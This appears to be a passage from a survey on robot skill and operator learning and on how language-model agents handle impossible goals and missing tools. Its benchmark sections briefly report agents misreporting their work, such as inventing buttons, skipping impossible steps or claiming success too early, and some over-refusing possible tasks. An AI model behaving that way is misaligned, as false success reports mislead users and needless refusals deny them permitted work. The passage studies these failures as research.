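Many newer systems have a language model write a program for the robot instead. *AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026), a paper on surgical robots, credits Code as Policy with pioneering this approach. A program can contain loops, arithmetic and conditions, so it can combine commands in ways that SayCan's list doesn't allow. But it can call only functions that exist. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), the instructions for the coding agent include a list of functions and the warning that "nothing outside it exists at run time". The list is still fixed, but each function often does less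 than one of SayCan's skills.

### Skills made from built-in controllers

In *Autonomous Skill Acquisition on a Mobile Manipulator* (2011), Konidaris, Kuindersma and colleagues had a robot add to its own set of actions. The robot, a two-armed uBot-5 that balances on wheels, started with controllers for driving up to an object it could see and for moving its hand to one of seven positions. In the first of two rooms, it had to press a button and pull a handle to open a door, then press a switch in the compartment behind it. It had to find out how each object worked and in what order to use them. After five attempts it had found the best sequence, which reduced its time from about 13 minutes to about three.

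An algorithm then split five recordings of this solution into ten skills, such as "align with the button" and "push the button". It starts a new skill where a different set of measurements, such as the distance from the hand to the handle, becomes best for predicting the remaining reward, or where a segment gets too complex.

The second room had the same kinds of objects in a different arrangement, and the robot reused only the skills for handling objects. It took an average of 786 seconds to solve this room for the first time with its original controllers alone, and 409 seconds when it also had the acquired skills. Each average comes from eight runs, and the slowest run with the acquired skills was faster than the fastest run without them.

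"Push the button" combines two controller commands, so the robot no longer had to discover that pair by trial and error. The researchers also encouraged it to use its new skills by initially treating each basic hand movement as if it took three hours. Jong and colleagues had found that restricting an agent's choices can by itself speed up learning, and this experiment doesn't separate that effect from the benefit of having the skills.

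The robot gained new policies for controlling the same motors. It could already solve both rooms with its original controllers, so the skills saved time but did not let it reach any new goals. The designers also supplied a lot, including visual tags on the objects, labels identifying each object, and the sets of measurements the algorithm chose from.

### Symbols learned from sensor readings

*Robots, Skills, and Symbols* (Konidaris, 2013), a short summary of this work, contrasts it with the approach used for Shakey, the robot for which Nilsson and Fikes wrote their planner. Shakey's designers first wrote a symbolic description of the world, then the programs that connected it to the robot's sensors and motors. Konidaris argues that a robot could hardly learn in that order, because it would have to invent symbols that refer to nothing it can sense and then find a meaning for them. He proposes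 that the robot learn skills first and derive the symbols from them.

In the 2018 paper on skills and symbols, a mobile manipulator named Anathema Device already had its skills and learned the symbols it needed to plan with them. It learned these symbols from three-dimensional scans, map positions and joint angles. One symbol is true when a cupboard door is open, and the robot needs it to determine whether it can pick up a bottle inside.

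The theory had to change for this purpose. The version with sets of states asks whether a plan is certain to work, and few plans on a physical robot are. Konidaris and colleagues therefore replaced the set of states in which a skill may end with a probability distribution $Z(s)$, and the set in which a skill may start with a probability $P(I_o \mid s)$ that it can start in state $s$. The chance that skill $o$ can run next is then

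$$\int P(I_o \mid s)\, Z(s)\, ds,$$

and the robot can estimate a whole plan's chance of success by working through it in this way.

Anathema Device gained a better description of its actions, but no new movements. Konidaris and colleagues explain the value of such a description with a robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock. On a small grid, on a large grid and with a real robot arm, the same four yes-or-no variables are enough for planning: whether the robot is near the key, whether it holds the key, whether it is next to the lock, and whether the lock is open. Extra joints and sensors make the skills harder to create, but once the robot has them, planning is equally simple in all three cases.

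### Choosing what to practise

Even with the right symbols, a plan fails if the robot performs one of its skills badly. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Kumar, Silver and colleagues (2024) studied how a robot should use its free time to improve. They used Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm. People had written the control programs and the operators, which stayed fixed. The robot learned only which numbers to feed into a program, such as those that set where on a table to put an object down.

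In one task, Spot has to put a ball on a table. The table slopes, so the ball rolls off unless it is inside a ring. The ring stays in place only on the left side of the table, because the right side is too smooth. Spot's planner has an operator for placing the ball directly on the table, but this never works.

Kumar and colleagues deal with such operators by tracking each skill's *competence* $c$, the probability that it achieves its intended result. If the steps of a plan succeed independently, the plan succeeds with probability $c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n$. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest total of $-\log c_i$, which is the plan most likely to succeed.

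Suppose picking up an object works 90% of the time, putting the ball directly on the table 2%, placing the ring 50% and putting the ball in the ring 80%. The short plan succeeds with probability $0.9 \times 0.02 = 1.8\%$. The plan with the ring succeeds with probability $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 32.4\%$, so the planner chooses the longer plan. Once the robot has a record of how often the inaccurate operator fails, that operator does little harm.

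To choose what to practise, the robot predicts how much one more round of practice would improve each skill, and how much that would help with the tasks people give it. If it practised whichever skill fails most often, it might waste all its free time trying to put the ball straight on the table. The robot must also plan how to reach a state where it can practise. Spot needed up to 19 other steps before it could practise sweeping two toys into a bin. After a few hours of practising on its own, it had improved at both long tasks in the study. In three simulated environments, this method needed less practice than seven alternatives.

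Because the method looks only one round ahead, it can miss skills that are valuable in combination. *Deliberate Practice* (Vats, Harithas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that can earn a reward of 1 with one skill, or a reward of 4 by using two other skills in a row. Each skill works 10% of the time at first, and each round of practice adds ten percentage points. One round on the single skill raises the expected reward from 0.1 to 0.2. One round on either of the other two raises the expected reward of their plan from 0.04 to 0.08. A robot that looks one round ahead therefore practises only the single skill and ends with a reward of 1. With 20 rounds available, it could instead give nine to each of the other two skills and earn 4.

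Vats and colleagues' method divides the whole budget of rounds among the skills at once. If skill $u$ has competence $p_u$ and gains $\Delta_u$ per round, the method predicts a competence of $\min(1,\ p_u + \Delta_u b_u)$ after $b_u$ rounds. It then sets the numbers $b_u$ to maximise the expected reward, keeping their total within the budget.

The researchers tried this on a physical robot with two Franka arms. Toasting bread earned a reward of 1 and required practice at pressing the toaster's lever. Heating oatmeal earned 2 and required practice at both opening and closing a microwave. The robot practised making toast when it was allowed 30 attempts, and learned to make oatmeal when it was allowed 60.

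In a simulated test, placing an object in the top, middle or bottom drawer earned a reward of 1, 2 or 4. The method aimed for the top drawer with 100 attempts, the middle one with 150 and the bottom one with 250, while the competing methods kept to the easiest plan however many attempts they had. In a longer version that required up to ten steps, even random practice did better than the method of Kumar and colleagues. That method has no basis for choosing which skill to practice when no single round of practice on any skill would help, just as learning progress gives no guidance while every success rate is still zero.

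In the breakfast task, the planner had operators for starting the toaster and opening the microwave before the robot could do either reliably. SPOTTER addresses the reverse problem, in which the agent could physically move the ball but the planner had no operator for doing so. Practice adjusted how the breakfast robot moved and how hard it pushed, within safety limits. It added no operators. The planner could already plan for every goal, and practice let the robot carry out more of those plans. The physical evidence comes from one task with two budgets. The method also depends on a reasonable first guess about how fast each skill improves. If that guess is too optimistic, the robot may spend its time on a plan it can't master.

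### Operators from five minutes of play

Vats and colleagues supply operators and let the robot learn the movements. *SymSkill* (Shao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), developed at the University of Pennsylvania, learns predicates, operators and movements together. For the physical experiment, a person used a hand-held gripper to move a banana, a block and a pan lid around a table for about five minutes. A motion-capture system recorded the positions of the gripper and the objects, and a webcam filmed the scene. Nobody marked where one action ended and the next began.

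SymSkill turns such a recording into planning knowledge in four steps.

1. It cuts the recording wherever an object starts or stops moving.
2. For each movement, a vision-language model looks at four images and names the object towards which the held object is moving, such as a plate.
3. The system collects the positions of the moved object relative to the plate. From these it defines a predicate that is true when the object is close enough to its usual place there.
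4. It groups movements that change the same predicates, and turns each group into an operator with its own movement policy.

An operator's preconditions are all the predicates that were true before every movement in the group. If $T$ is the group, and $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the states before and after one of its movements, then

$$\mathrm{pre} = \bigcap_{(s_0,\, s_1) \in T} s_0.$$

From five minutes of play, SymSkill learned in this way that the lid must be off the pan before the robot can take anything out. But the formula also keeps any condition that happened to be true every time. The operator for picking something up from the red plate requires an object to be on the white plate, because that was true in every recording of the action. Similarly, the rule about the lid requires it to be on the dish rack, so the planner wouldn't take food out of an open pan whose lid was on the table. HyGOAL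 had a more extreme version of this problem, since it used the whole state as the precondition.

In simulation, Shao and colleagues used five to ten demonstrations for each of 12 single-step tasks and ran ten trials per task. SymSkill succeeded 85% of the time on average, but only 20% when moving an object from a counter to a stove. Without monitoring and replanning, the average was 65%. With diffusion policies, a standard kind of neural network for imitation, in place of the movement policies, the average was 3%.

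The physical robot learned 11 operators and carried out tasks of up to 12 steps. In one demonstration, it put a banana on a plate even though someone closed a pan, moved the plate and added an obstacle during the task. Shao and colleagues give no success rate for the physical robot, so its reliability is unclear.

SymSkill's goals have to be combinations of learned predicates. A user could ask for the banana to be put on the plate, but not halfway between two plates unless some recorded movement had ended there. Even if none had, the robot arm could presumably put it there. This physical robot has the same problem as the corridor robot, except that the limit comes from what a person chose to demonstrate.

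### ASPIRE and its library of repairs

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at NVIDIA in which coding agents write a robot's control program, run it, find out why it failed and repair it. The system stores the inputs, outputs, error messages and relevant images for every function call. In one simulated task, the robot found a radio on a table but never reached it. The log showed that its vision worked but the route planner kept returning errors, because the target position was too close to the table. The agent wrote a routine that tries to approach from other sides, and the robot picked up the radio.

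ASPIRE stores such a repair as a short text that describes the signs of the failure, when the repair applies and what to do, sometimes with a sketch of the code. A second agent must reproduce the success before ASPIRE adds the entry to its library. Each entry somewhat resembles an operator, but it is advice for a language model, and no planner could use it to compute which states the robot can reach. So ASPIRE's failure at a task doesn't prove that the robot's functions are insufficient.

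The researchers tested three skills from simulation on a physical robot with different arms and control functions. They measured effort in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. They counted tokens up to the first working program, or to the end of the budget if no program worked.

| Task | Success without stored skill | Success with it | Tokens without (millions) | Tokens with (millions) |
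|---|---|---|---|---|
| put a bowl on a plate | 20/20 | 20/20 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| lift a soda can | 13/20 | 19/20 | 61.9 | 6.6 |
| open and push a drawer | 0/20 | 11/20 | 334.9 | 81.7 |

The stored skill saved effort on every task. On the drawer task, no program worked without it, and the program that used it worked about half the time. The 20 trials measure how reliable a finished program is, but not how much programs vary from one programming attempt to the next, so the size of the benefit is less certain than it appears from the table.

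The same type of robot also learned to solve a Rubik's Cube. A separate program could supply the sequence of turns, so the hard part was holding the cube between two soft grippers and turning one layer without letting it slip. The agent wrote down what worked, and its underlying model didn't change. The first attempt ended after 51 minutes with the cube unsolved. The second solved it in 39 minutes with five turns, and the third in 77 minutes with 25 turns. The average time per turn fell from 17 minutes to eight and then to three.

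All of these are new programs for the same hardware. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed set of functions "bounds the behaviors the agent can express". If a task needs a kind of sensing or control that the functions don't provide, the agent has to approximate it or wait for people to add a function. The coding agent can't issue commands at a lower level than these functions, even where the robot's motors could do more.

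A simulated task shows how much an agent can still discover within such limits. The robot has to put a book under a shelf, but the gap is too low for a hand holding the book upright. Several language models wrote programs for this task using the same functions. Programs by Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded, and those by Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's program rolled the book flat, dropped it and pushed it under the shelf, which worked 22% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5's program knocked the book over without grasping it and pushed it in, which worked 68% of the time. The existing functions were enough to reach the goal, as in the case of the arm with the block and the towel, and the solution in both cases was to push.

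Better models also improved results on standard tests. With Claude Opus 5.5, ASPIRE averaged a 99% success rate across 80 simulated tasks.

### Graph-as-Policy

Graph-as-Policy, a system developed at Berkeley with NVIDIA and Bosch, gives coding agents less freedom (Chen, Xie and colleagues, *GaP*, 2026). The agents build a graph from a library that initially had 51 skills, including detecting an object and planning a grasp or a movement. They run the graph in simulation, look for the causes of failures and edit the graph. They may change a skill's inputs or connections, rewrite a short script, or swap one skill for another. The system rejects an edit that lowers the success rate or slows the robot down on 100 new simulated cases.

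In one task, the robot has to turn on a stove, put a pan of popcorn on it, take the pan off and turn the stove off. The first graph succeeded 33% of the time in simulation. The agents saw from the simulator's output that the gripper wasn't touching the pan, so they switched to a different mix of grasping methods. They then changed the instruction to the vision system so that it looked for the pan's handle, and adjusted where the robot set the pan down. The success rate rose to 94% after at most two and a half hours of rehearsal.

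The researchers then ran the graphs on physical robots. On three tasks, they compared the graphs with TiPToP, which combines a symbolic planner with a motion planner.

| Physical task | Graph-as-Policy | TiPToP |
|---|---|---|
| put a named grocery item in a basket | 25/25 | 8/25 |
| pack groceries | 28/30 | 10/30 |
| make popcorn | 18/20 | 0/20 |
| insert a USB-C cable | 121/130 | not tested |

Rehearsal improved how the robot selected and combined its skills but added no new skills to its library. The popcorn robot could already grasp and place things, and the agents found a combination of these skills that worked for this pan.

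The results depend on knowing the workspace in advance and having three-dimensional models of the objects, so they may not carry over to other settings. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that Graph-as-Policy completed none of the physical tasks when tested on a different robot. Errors ended the programs because they had few ways to recover. Comparisons by competitors and results on tasks chosen by a system's own developers both deserve some caution.

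Chen and colleagues also tested vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Two such models, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, had success rates of 96% and 97% on a standard simulated grocery test. When the researchers varied and swapped the positions of the items and the basket, both fell to 20%, while Graph-as-Policy scored 97%. When Graph-as-Policy first moved the robot's camera above the right item and then handed control to the network, success rose to 39% and 66%, respectively, with no change to the networks themselves. In terms of options, Graph-as-Policy had brought the robot closer to the states where the network's skill can start.

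Practice could instead improve the network. *AGRO-SUVIDE* cites ENPIRE, a system that aims to improve robot policies in the real world. Vats and colleagues consider reinforcement learning still too slow for the short breaks in a robot's work, so their breakfast robot tuned only a few parameters per skill.

Zhang (2026) reports in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that Graph-as-Policy can also learn from failures on a physical robot. In a test at Berkeley, a robot had to wipe ink off a metal rod with a sponge. OpenAI's Astra model used a video of a real robot to build a simulation in under an hour, including how the sponge deforms, and the system then wrote and rehearsed a program. In one trial, the robot misjudged the rod's weight and knocked it over. The researchers gave the model a video of this failure, and it corrected both the simulation and the program. Zhang also reports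 that Ambi Robotics uses the approach to update its parcel-sorting robots. In tests, each robot sorted over 15,000 more parcels a year, and about 30% of the company's American robots had the updates by November 2026.

### Building a missing tool

None of these robots gained a new gripper or tool. A tool can matter as much as a skill, because a gripper can't drive in a nail without a hammer. Nair and Chernova (2020), in *Feature Guided Search for Creative Problem Solving Through Tool Construction*, consider a robot that has to hang a painting and has no hammer. It can build a tool by joining nearby objects, but it has to work out which ones to use. With ten objects, there are 90 ways to choose a handle and a head, and 720 ways to choose three parts with different roles.

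Their method adds a score for the objects to a standard search. An ordinary planner explores the state with the lowest $g(s) + h(s)$, where $g$ is the cost so far and $h$ is an estimate of the cost still to come. Nair and Chernova use

$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s) - \phi(s),$$

where $\phi$ measures how well the objects suit the tool in shape and material, and whether they can be attached to each other. An unsuitable combination gets $\phi = -\infty$, so its cost is infinite and the search drops it. If no plan is left, the robot searches again using shape alone, in case its sensors were wrong about the materials or attachments. The plan can also change to suit the tool. If the available objects don't make a good hammer but do make a screwdriver, the robot can tighten a screw instead of hammering a nail.

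Nair and Chernova tested the method on six kinds of tool, including ladles, rakes and squeegees. It reduced search effort by about 93% compared with standard methods.

They present their work in the context of MacGyver problems, whose goals the agent can't currently reach. On a strict reading, their robot doesn't face one, because joining objects is already an action in its planner's domain. Removing that action from the planner, without changing the robot's arm, would make hanging the painting a MacGyver problem.

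Whether the hammer makes an unachievable goal achievable depends on which actions we count. If the robot's primitive actions are enough to join the parts, building the hammer doesn't let it reach any state it couldn't already reach from the start, just as learning an option doesn't. Building it may even put some states out of reach, if the robot can't take the hammer apart again. The benefit is that the goal is now only a few actions away.

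If a robot can use a hammer but can't make one, and the room contains only loose hammer parts, no sequence of its actions will hang a painting. The goal becomes achievable if a person joins the parts and hands over the hammer, because this puts the robot in a state it couldn't reach alone. Delivering a missing part has the same effect for a robot that can do the joining. Fitting a new gripper that can press the parts together also makes the goal achievable.

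Nair and Chernova also mention work by Wicaksono and Sheh on making tools with a 3D printer. If a robot can operate the printer and has enough material, every tool it could print counts as implicit in its world, including tools nobody has designed yet. This is a very broad use of "implicit", because the robot may have no practical way to find the right design. The crew of Apollo 13 were in a similar position when they built a makeshift carbon dioxide filter. The parts had been on board since launch, but someone had to work out how to combine them.

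## Tests of language-model agents on unreachable goals and new tools

ASPIRE's coding agents could write any program, but those programs could call only functions on a fixed list. Most language-model agents have a similar limit. The software around the model gives it a list of *tools*, such as searching the web, reading a file or clicking a point on the screen. The model writes the name of a tool and its inputs, and the software runs the tool and returns the result. The agent's action set is this list of tools, not the model's much larger vocabulary.

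Such an agent therefore rarely has the corridor robot's difficulty with stating goals. If a user asks it to pay an invoice, the model can restate the goal, split it into steps and explain each one, whether or not any tool makes payments. A classical planner with no payment operator would search and, if the problem were small enough, report that no plan exists. A language model can answer without searching, so it can write a plausible plan that includes a step none of its tools can carry out.

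A language model's wide vocabulary can also fill gaps in a planner's knowledge. *Creative Problem Solving in Large Language and Vision Models* gives the example of a robot that has to move beans from a jar to a cooker. Its scooping action requires an object that can hold things. The robot has a glass but no spoon, and its knowledge base doesn't record that a glass can hold things. A language model could supply that fact, and the robot could then plan for the goal with its existing scooping action, but the fact wouldn't help a robot that had no such action.

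### Planning problems with no solution

The first systematic tests used puzzles about stacking blocks. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. They took 100 solvable problems from PlanBench, a collection of planning tests for language models, and made each goal impossible by adding a condition. For example, a goal might require block A to be on B, B on C, and C on A.

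The model recognised 27 of the 100 impossible problems as impossible. It returned an empty plan for 19 and a complete but useless plan for the other 54. It did not call any of the 600 solvable problems impossible. Earlier models generally did not call any problem impossible.

When the researchers replaced the names in the problems with random strings, o1-preview recognised only 16 of the 100 unsolvable problems and wrongly called 69 of the 600 solvable ones (11.5%) impossible. On this mix of problems, about four in five of its claims of impossibility were therefore wrong.

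These goals contradict themselves, so no new action could make them reachable. A more recent test includes goals that are out of reach because something is missing. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 tasks written in ordinary language and checks every action against a formal model that the agents can't see. Ten of the tasks are unsolvable because of small changes, such as removing the only truck in the destination city or lowering a server's capacity below the demand.

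The agents rarely called a task impossible, but they were nearly always right when they did. They recognised an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 attempts and called a solvable one impossible in one of 1,440. Agents that wrote a whole plan at once made 22 of the 32 correct claims, and 13 of those 22 were about a single task in which the robot could never pick up a ball.

Other agents acted step by step and could check the current state at any time, but they checked it before only 7.3% of their actions. When they failed to recognise an unsolvable task, they usually continued until they tried an action whose preconditions didn't hold, which ended the attempt. Adding a second call to the model to criticise each proposed action didn't help, and agents with this critic recognised none of the unsolvable tasks.

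Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, which don't reason at length, so their results are weak evidence about current models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) describes how quickly language models have improved at planning. GPT-3.5 solved none of the newly written tasks, while GPT-5 did about as well as leading classical planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive with the strongest of those planners even when the names in the tasks were replaced with meaningless ones.

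A model that gets better at planning may not get equally better at recognising that no plan exists. It can find a plan by guessing well and checking the guess, but to rule out every plan it needs an argument that covers every possible sequence of actions, as a certificate of unsolvability does. In the 2026 test, GPT-4o solved 78% of the solvable tasks when prompted to reason step by step, but recognised only three of the ten unsolvable ones.

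People who design tests can overlook impossible goals too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that a well-known test of reasoning models included river-crossing puzzles with no solution. The boat held three people, which makes the puzzle solvable for at most five pairs of travellers. The original researchers used more than five pairs and treated the models' failure on those puzzles as evidence about their reasoning.

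### Computer tasks that nobody could complete

An agent that operates a desktop computer sees the screen and can click, type and scroll. OSWorld, a standard test for such agents, has 361 tasks. According to Epoch AI, about 8% of them are impossible by design, typically because the user asks for something that an application doesn't support. The agent should respond to these tasks by saying that they can't be done.

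Agents respond badly to unreachable goals in several ways. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) describes a user asking an agent to click the back arrow to reply to an email. The agent clicks it, although this doesn't open a reply. In other cases, an agent mentions the conflict in its reasoning but acts anyway. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) also describes agents that invent buttons, fill in the wrong fields, skip the impossible step or report success too early. These errors can do more harm than a reported failure, because the user may believe that the task is finished.

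*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 181 office tasks. Judging by the reported percentages, 12 of the tasks were impossible, because of problems such as dead web addresses, missing files and accounts the agent couldn't log in to. GPT-5.2 recognised three of the 12 as impossible, the best result from a general-purpose model. Most models recognised one or none.

An agent made by the automation company UiPath recognised six of the 12 impossible tasks. But it completed almost none of the possible ones, and Li and colleagues attribute its score to a habit of judging tasks incomplete, which is the correct judgement when a task is impossible.

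A newer model did much better on a different test. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (openJiuwen team, Huawei, 2026) describes an agent built around Claude Opus 5 that inspects the computer before it starts a task. It can look at files, settings and installed software but isn't supposed to change them. It may end the task as impossible only if it records what it found and gives a reason.

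To measure what the inspection contributed, the team removed it, along with the background knowledge it supplied, and ran 50 OSWorld tasks, 14 of them impossible. The agent still identified all 14, but it also declared one of the 36 possible tasks impossible. That task was to convert a RAW file (unprocessed camera data) into a JPEG using only the image editor GIMP. GIMP reported that it had no loader for such files, and the agent confirmed that neither of two suitable helper programs was installed. The agent had completed the same task in earlier runs. With the inspection, the agent got all 50 tasks right.

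This result comes from one run on 14 impossible tasks. OSWorld has been public since 2024, so the tasks may have been in the model's training data. Most of them also require knowledge of what an application can do, whereas an agent has to find out for itself that a web page or file is missing. The contrast with WindowsWorld therefore probably overstates the progress between the two generations of models. Even so, the 2024 pattern of a leading model missing most impossible goals no longer holds everywhere.

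Designers who want few misses and few false alarms often have an agent attempt a task it suspects is impossible before giving up. An unnecessary attempt wastes some steps, but stopping too soon means failing a task the agent could have completed. The planning model in *CURA* (2026) receives a list of possible obstacles, including missing hardware, uninstalled software and nonexistent features. It must report any suspicion at the start but write a plan anyway. A second agent then attempts the plan and confirms that the task is impossible only if the attempt fails. When the openJiuwen agent suspects a task is impossible but lacks the required evidence, it tries the application's own method once.

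### When the tool list lacks what the goal needs

The test closest to a missing operator is to take a task that agents can do and remove the tool they need. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, did this with tasks from four existing collections. They ran several agents on each task and recorded the set of tools $S_j$ used in each successful run $j$. They treated the tools common to all these runs as critical, and removed them from the tool list $T$:

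$$C = \bigcap_j S_j, \qquad T' = T \setminus C.$$

A task may be possible without a tool even if every successful agent used it, so two people checked a sample of 283 tasks. They judged 268 of them (95%) impossible with the remaining tools. In one of the exceptions, the method had removed a dictionary but left an encyclopedia and a search engine.

This produced 1,036 impossible tasks. The researchers told each model to first consider whether its tools were sufficient and to reply "STOP" if one was missing. The best of nine models, GPT-5.5, failed to stop on 23.5% of tasks, averaged across the collections. The worst, the small model Qwen3.5-9B, failed to stop on 73.9%. In simulated customer service, where a task can take many steps that depend on one another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on 99% of the time. Runs that carried on and failed used two to five times as many tokens as runs that stopped.

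Having one model plan and another act greatly improved results. Qwen3.5-122B failed to stop on 57.8% of tasks when it worked alone, compared with 2.6% when it planned and GPT-OSS-120B carried out the plans. Cheng and colleagues suggest that listing the required abilities before the first action exposes the missing ones. That is plausible, but they tested these pairs only on impossible tasks, so a planner that rejected every request would have scored perfectly.

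Cheng and colleagues also report that models answered hundreds of the impossible tasks correctly, perhaps because they remembered the answers from training. Their evidence doesn't support this number. They count 223 such answers for GPT-5.5, the same as the number of runs in which it failed to stop. The other models' counts match in the same way. A hand check of 100 cases is more informative. In 91 of them, the model answered without using any of the required tools. A model may not need a tool if a task only asks for a fact, but the researchers had instructed the models not to replace missing tools with their own knowledge.

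A model that recognises a contradiction in a request may not notice when a tool it needs is missing. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 impossible cases of four kinds for *Agent Planning Benchmark* and measured how often each model refused them.

| Model | Contradictory request | Missing information | Missing tool | Inaccessible image or video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
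| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72% | 11% | 7% | 64% |

All four models refused most of the contradictory requests, which they could detect just from the wording. To detect a missing tool, a model has to work out what the goal requires and compare that with its tool list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B rarely managed this. These are 2025 models. Refusal rates alone can't show whether a model refuses the right requests.

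### Agents that add to their own tools

An agent that recognises it lacks a tool may be able to make one. In 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and uses GPT-4 to write its own programs. When a program achieves its task, Voyager stores it in a library with a short description. Later it retrieves relevant programs and can call them from new ones, so a program for making a pickaxe can use an earlier one for collecting wood. In the developers' comparison, a version without the library stopped making much progress in the later stages of the game.

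Each stored program is an option, but like ASPIRE's library entries, its description lists no preconditions or effects for a classical planner to use.

Wong, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Adaptive Planning Representations with Natural Language Guidance*, had a language model write the missing operators as well. Their system, Ada, works in four steps.

1. GPT-3.5 divides a task such as "bring a hot egg to the table" into steps. It may name actions that don't exist yet, such as `heat-object`.
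2. It writes preconditions and effects for each new action, using predicates that the designers have supplied.
3. Fast Downward looks for a plan made of these operators. For each operator in the plan, the system then searches for primitive actions that produce its effects.
4. The system keeps an operator if it has appeared in enough plans and worked often enough.

The last step keeps an operator only if $b > \tau_b$ and $s/b > \tau_r$, where $b$ is the number of times the operator has appeared in plans, $s$ is the number of times its effects occurred, and $\tau_b$ and $\tau_r$ are thresholds set by the researchers. This test removed some plausible mistakes, such as an operator GPT-3.5 proposed for cleaning objects with a towel. In the simulated house, an object counts as clean only after the agent washes it in a sink.

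Wong and colleagues compared Ada with three other methods, each of which also used GPT-3.5.

| Method | What it stores | Minecraft: mining | Minecraft: crafting | Minecraft: combined | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| search through primitive actions | nothing | 31% | 9% | 9% | 21% |
| model predicts subgoals, as in SayCan | nothing | 33% | 36% | 6% | 2% |
| model writes programs, as in Voyager | programs | 15% | 39% | 10% | 2% |
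| Ada | operators | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |

The first row is the most direct comparison with having no library. Both methods used the same primitive actions, so the learned operators helped only by making plans easier to find. For the combined tasks, which required up to 26 operators, Ada used only operators it had learned from the mining and crafting tasks.

The third row is less informative about program libraries in general because it shows results for the researchers' own version of Voyager, in which the language model also had to plan and choose among hundreds of stored functions. Models now plan far better than GPT-3.5 did, so the advantage of using a classical planner instead has probably shrunk. The researchers also supplied Ada's predicates, so Ada could learn new operators but not new kinds of condition.

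More recent agents have learned tools to use on websites. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025) describes an agent that turns successful sequences of clicks and typing into programs, such as one that searches for a product, and tests each program before keeping it. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the agent succeeded 40.4% of the time, compared with 36.3% when it stored its routines as text and 32.7% when it stored nothing. The gain is smaller than Ada's, but the comparison is cleaner because all three versions used the same underlying agent. In 2026, ASPIRE's stored repairs gave a physical robot a similar advantage.

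Other agents write programs for the current task without building a library of them. The openJiuwen team describes CoAct-1, a 2025 system that gives each part of a task either to an agent that operates the screen or to one that writes and runs scripts. CoAct-1 scored about 61% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. The team's own agent, which can choose between a click and a command at every step, scored 93.5%. Anthropic's agent, using the same model, scored 83.4%. These agents differ in many other ways, so the scores don't show how much the scripts contributed.

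### Fixed controls and an unknown goal

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an agent in a series of small game-like environments with a few fixed controls. Nobody tells the agent what the controls do or what counts as winning, so it has to discover its operators and goal by acting instead of starting with them. The goals are all achievable, since people could solve every environment when the foundation launched the test in March 2026 (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*). The leading models scored under 1% at that time.

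By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, lower than the 79% that Mowshowitz reports for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

Agents have improved since March because they became better at discovering what their controls do and which outcomes to aim for. The controls stayed fixed, so the gains didn't come from new primitive actions. Astra's two scores differ by about 30 points, which shows that the setup around a model can also determine which achievable goals the agent reaches.

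### An agent that can write and run code

The distinction between plannable and achievable goals is easiest to overlook when an agent can write and run code, because it then seems able to make any tool it lacks. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tasks, a model correctly refused to produce a UUID, a long random identifier, because it had no tool for generating one. If it could run Python, it could generate a UUID with a single line of code, and refusing would be a mistake.

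Let $K$ be the commands that the agent can already carry out on its computer, with the permissions and connections it has. Running a program $p$ means carrying out commands from $K$ in an order that the program's loops and conditions determine. The argument about options therefore applies here too, and adding $p$ leaves the reachable set unchanged:

$$R_{K \cup \{p\}}(s_0) = R_K(s_0).$$

The program can still make a goal plannable. Suppose a user wants 400 photographs renamed by the date they were taken, and the agent has commands for reading a file and for renaming one. It could do the job with 800 commands. If it instead writes and tests a program that does this for any folder, and records what the program requires and changes, later plans can include "rename the photographs by date" as one step. An inaccurate record would be as harmful as an inaccurate operator, so Ada and Voyager try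 out new actions before storing them.

An agent with an internet connection and permission to install software can also download programs it didn't write. The download is another sequence of commands from $K$, so anything the software can do on that computer was already achievable. As with the 3D printer, "achievable" here includes far more than the agent will ever think of writing or downloading.

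Some goals stay out of reach whatever program the agent writes. A program can calculate the amount due on an invoice and draft the payment, but the agent can't pay without access to an account and a payment service. Without a camera, it can generate a realistic picture of the room but can't photograph it. Even with a flawless program for picking up a book, it can't do so unless the computer controls a robot that can lift the book. Time and memory impose limits too, since a program that would need a thousand years to finish doesn't help the user. A person can bring some of these goals within reach by opening an account for the agent, plugging in a camera or connecting a robot.

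Whether code can achieve a goal also depends on what the user is asking for. The openJiuwen team's rule distinguishes a request for a result from a request for a capability. A script that converts a RAW file to JPEG achieves the goal if the user only wants a JPEG, but not if the user wants GIMP to do the conversion. The same problem came up with the block and the towel.

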